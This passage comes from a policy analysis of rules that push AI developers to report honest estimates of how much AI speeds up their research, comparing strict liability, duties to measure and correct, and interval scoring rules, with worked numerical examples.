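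Firms have more reason to investigate when they can publish good results and withhold bad ones. A duty to disclose known results removes that option, so fewer firms investigate. Polinsky and Shavell show that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better for the public. The effect is probably weaker for AI, because there are only a few leading developers and everyone expects them to have some idea of their own speed, so silence wouldn't hide much.

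In the same model, strict liability makes the two disclosure rules equivalent, because buyers know they will receive compensation and so don't need the information. That result doesn't apply to the multiplier, because a fine would not restore the months a regulator lost by relying on a figure that was too low.

Some industries appear to have chosen ignorance. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, reports that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce. People who sued over an illness had to produce research linking it to the product. A manufacturer that had done no research could generally avoid liability, while one that had done some might have created evidence against itself. Wagner also blames failures in markets and regulation, so liability law alone doesn't explain the 80%. But a regulator that had to prove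 a multiplier false would similarly depend on the developer's research.

### What strict liability does well

Under strict liability, a court would not need to decide what the officer knew. As Shavell (2005) points out in *Liability for Accidents*, a court applying strict liability needs to observe only the harm, while under negligence it must also decide how much care was appropriate and how much the defendant took. For a certified multiplier, the court would compare two numbers without reading anyone's emails. The officer would gain nothing by avoiding the analysts, and the parties would not have to litigate good faith for a decade, as some hospices did.

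Strict liability also encourages care that courts can't see. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. An inspector can check that a developer sent its survey to 200 people, but can't easily check how hard the analysts thought about why their colleagues might exaggerate. A developer that pays for every error has a reason to do both properly.

A well-designed strict rule could make honest reporting the developer's best choice. Suppose that every developer must report a single figure, which rules out vague answers, and pays $1 million for each 0.1 of error in either direction. The formula for the best percentile then gives 50%, so the developer reports its median, 1.9, and has no reason to shade it. Its average fine is about $2.4 million. The better study would cut that to $1.2 million, which gives the developer a financial reason to measure.

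This rule works well if the true multiplier eventually becomes known, but the regulator will have only another estimate. If that estimate is as uncertain as the developer's and their errors are independent, the chance of a fine under the 10% rule rises from 53% to 66%. The better study then reduces it only to about 57%, and even a developer that knew the exact multiplier would face a 53% chance of a fine.

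The liability rule therefore mostly pushes developers to guess the regulator's method instead of measuring more carefully. Anthropic's March staff poll falls on one side of the threshold of 2 under Kwa's conversion and on the other side under Cotra's. A developer would learn more about its likely fine by finding out which conversion the regulator prefers than by running a better survey.

Wagner distinguishes two kinds of scientific uncertainty that courts tend to confuse. *Preventable* uncertainty exists because nobody has done the research. *Trans-scientific* uncertainty, a term from the physicist Alvin Weinberg, concerns questions that researchers can frame scientifically but cannot answer. For example, to show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, researchers would have to feed it to three million animals and compare them with three million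 others.

Some error in the multiplier is preventable, such as error from a badly worded survey, but some remains because nobody can observe the research the company would have done without AI. If no study could bring the spread of the analysts' belief below 0.12, even the most careful developer would have about a 40% chance of missing by more than 10%. Under strict liability, it would pay a fine for such a miss even though no study could have given it the information to avoid it.

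### Requiring a study, a method and corrections

A law could reduce ignorance directly by requiring developers to measure the speedup. Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, proposes liability rules that would make corporations disclose what they know and investigate what they have chosen not to know. In the example, a compulsory study that halved the spread would also halve the shading. If understatement were penalized three times as heavily as overstatement, the developer's best report would fall from 2.1 to about 2.0.

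But a developer can comply with a duty to measure and still learn little. Polinsky and Shavell note that such a duty would remove the harmful effect of compulsory disclosure if regulators could enforce it perfectly, but regulators know too little to specify the right research. For instance, American manufacturers have to test bicycle brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. Similarly, a rule that required a survey about coding could miss most of AI's effect on choosing which experiments to run.

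Disclosing the method makes shading easier to detect. With the officer's labor uplift of 3.2, the developer would have to raise the exponent from 0.55 to about 0.64 to report 2.1, or lower it to about 0.46 to report 1.7. A reader who sees the exponent can ask why it changed since last quarter, or recalculate the speedup with a different one. If the developer always uses the same exponent, the trend in reported speedups can be informative even if their level is wrong.

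Disclosure won't reveal whether the developer believes its exponent. It also doesn't help much if the developer chose a convenient method in the first quarter and has used it ever since.

Developers could also have a duty to correct their reports. Suppose a developer certifies 1.9, then runs a second study that is as informative as its earlier evidence and on its own gives an estimate of 2.3. Weighting the old and new evidence equally gives a best estimate of about 2.1 and a 65% chance that the multiplier is at least 2, which the regulator would want to know promptly.

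Under a strict rule, correcting a figure would amount to admitting a violation, so the law would have to protect developers who made the original estimate honestly, as the pollution inventory does for reasonable estimates. A developer might still avoid the second study because it has a one-in-three chance of pushing the estimate past the threshold. A duty to correct therefore works best alongside a duty to keep measuring. Correction also can't help with an error that no later evidence exposes.

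### Scoring a range

Vagueness is hard to punish because a wide range may be honest. Statisticians have a way to penalize width without encouraging false precision. Gneiting and Raftery (2007), in *Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation*, discuss "proper" rules, under which forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they believe. One of these is the interval score, where lower is better:

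score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which x falls outside the range).

Here l and u are the lower and upper ends of the range, x is the true value, and α is how often the range is supposed to miss x. For a 95% range, α is 0.05 and 2/α is 40. If x is inside the range, the developer's score is the width of the range. If the developer reports a 95% range of 1.8 to 2.0 and the true value is 2.2, the score is 0.2 + 40 × 0.2 = 8.2.

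Suppose the developer considers raising the top of its range by 0.01. This adds 0.01 to its score for certain and saves 0.40 if the truth is above the new top, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of that is more than 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The same reasoning applies at the bottom, so the best range is the analysts' honest 95% range, which leaves a 2.5% chance of a miss on each side.

The table shows the average scores for three possible reports, given what the analysts believe.

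| Reported range | Width | Average penalty for misses | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 to 2.0 | 0.2 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| 1.4 to 2.6 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 1.2 to 3.0 | 1.8 | Almost 0 | 1.8 |

A fine proportional to this score would penalize false precision heavily and padding slightly. It would also reward better measurement, since halving the spread of the analysts' belief would roughly halve their best average score, to about 0.7. But the fine would have to be large enough to deter padding. At $1 million a point, padding the range would cost the developer only about $360,000, which it might willingly pay to keep the regulator uncertain.

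The formula still needs a value for x. If the regulator uses its own estimate, and that estimate is as uncertain as the developer's, the developer does best by reporting a 95% range for what the *regulator* will find. That range is about 1.2 to 3.0, the same one that looked evasive before, so the score would encourage the vagueness it was supposed to prevent.

A regulator could instead score forecasts of results it will later see. For example, the developer could give a 95% range for the labor uplift in next quarter's staff survey. Its penalty would be the width of the range plus 40 times the distance by which the result fell outside it. If the range was 3.0 to 4.5 and the survey gave 4.7, the penalty would be 1.5 + 40 × 0.2 = 9.5. After a couple of years, the regulator would know which developers tended to be overconfident and which padded their ranges. An outside body should run the survey,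 because a developer that ran its own could steer the result toward its forecast. But a developer could predict its staff's answers perfectly and still be wrong about how much AI speeds up its research.
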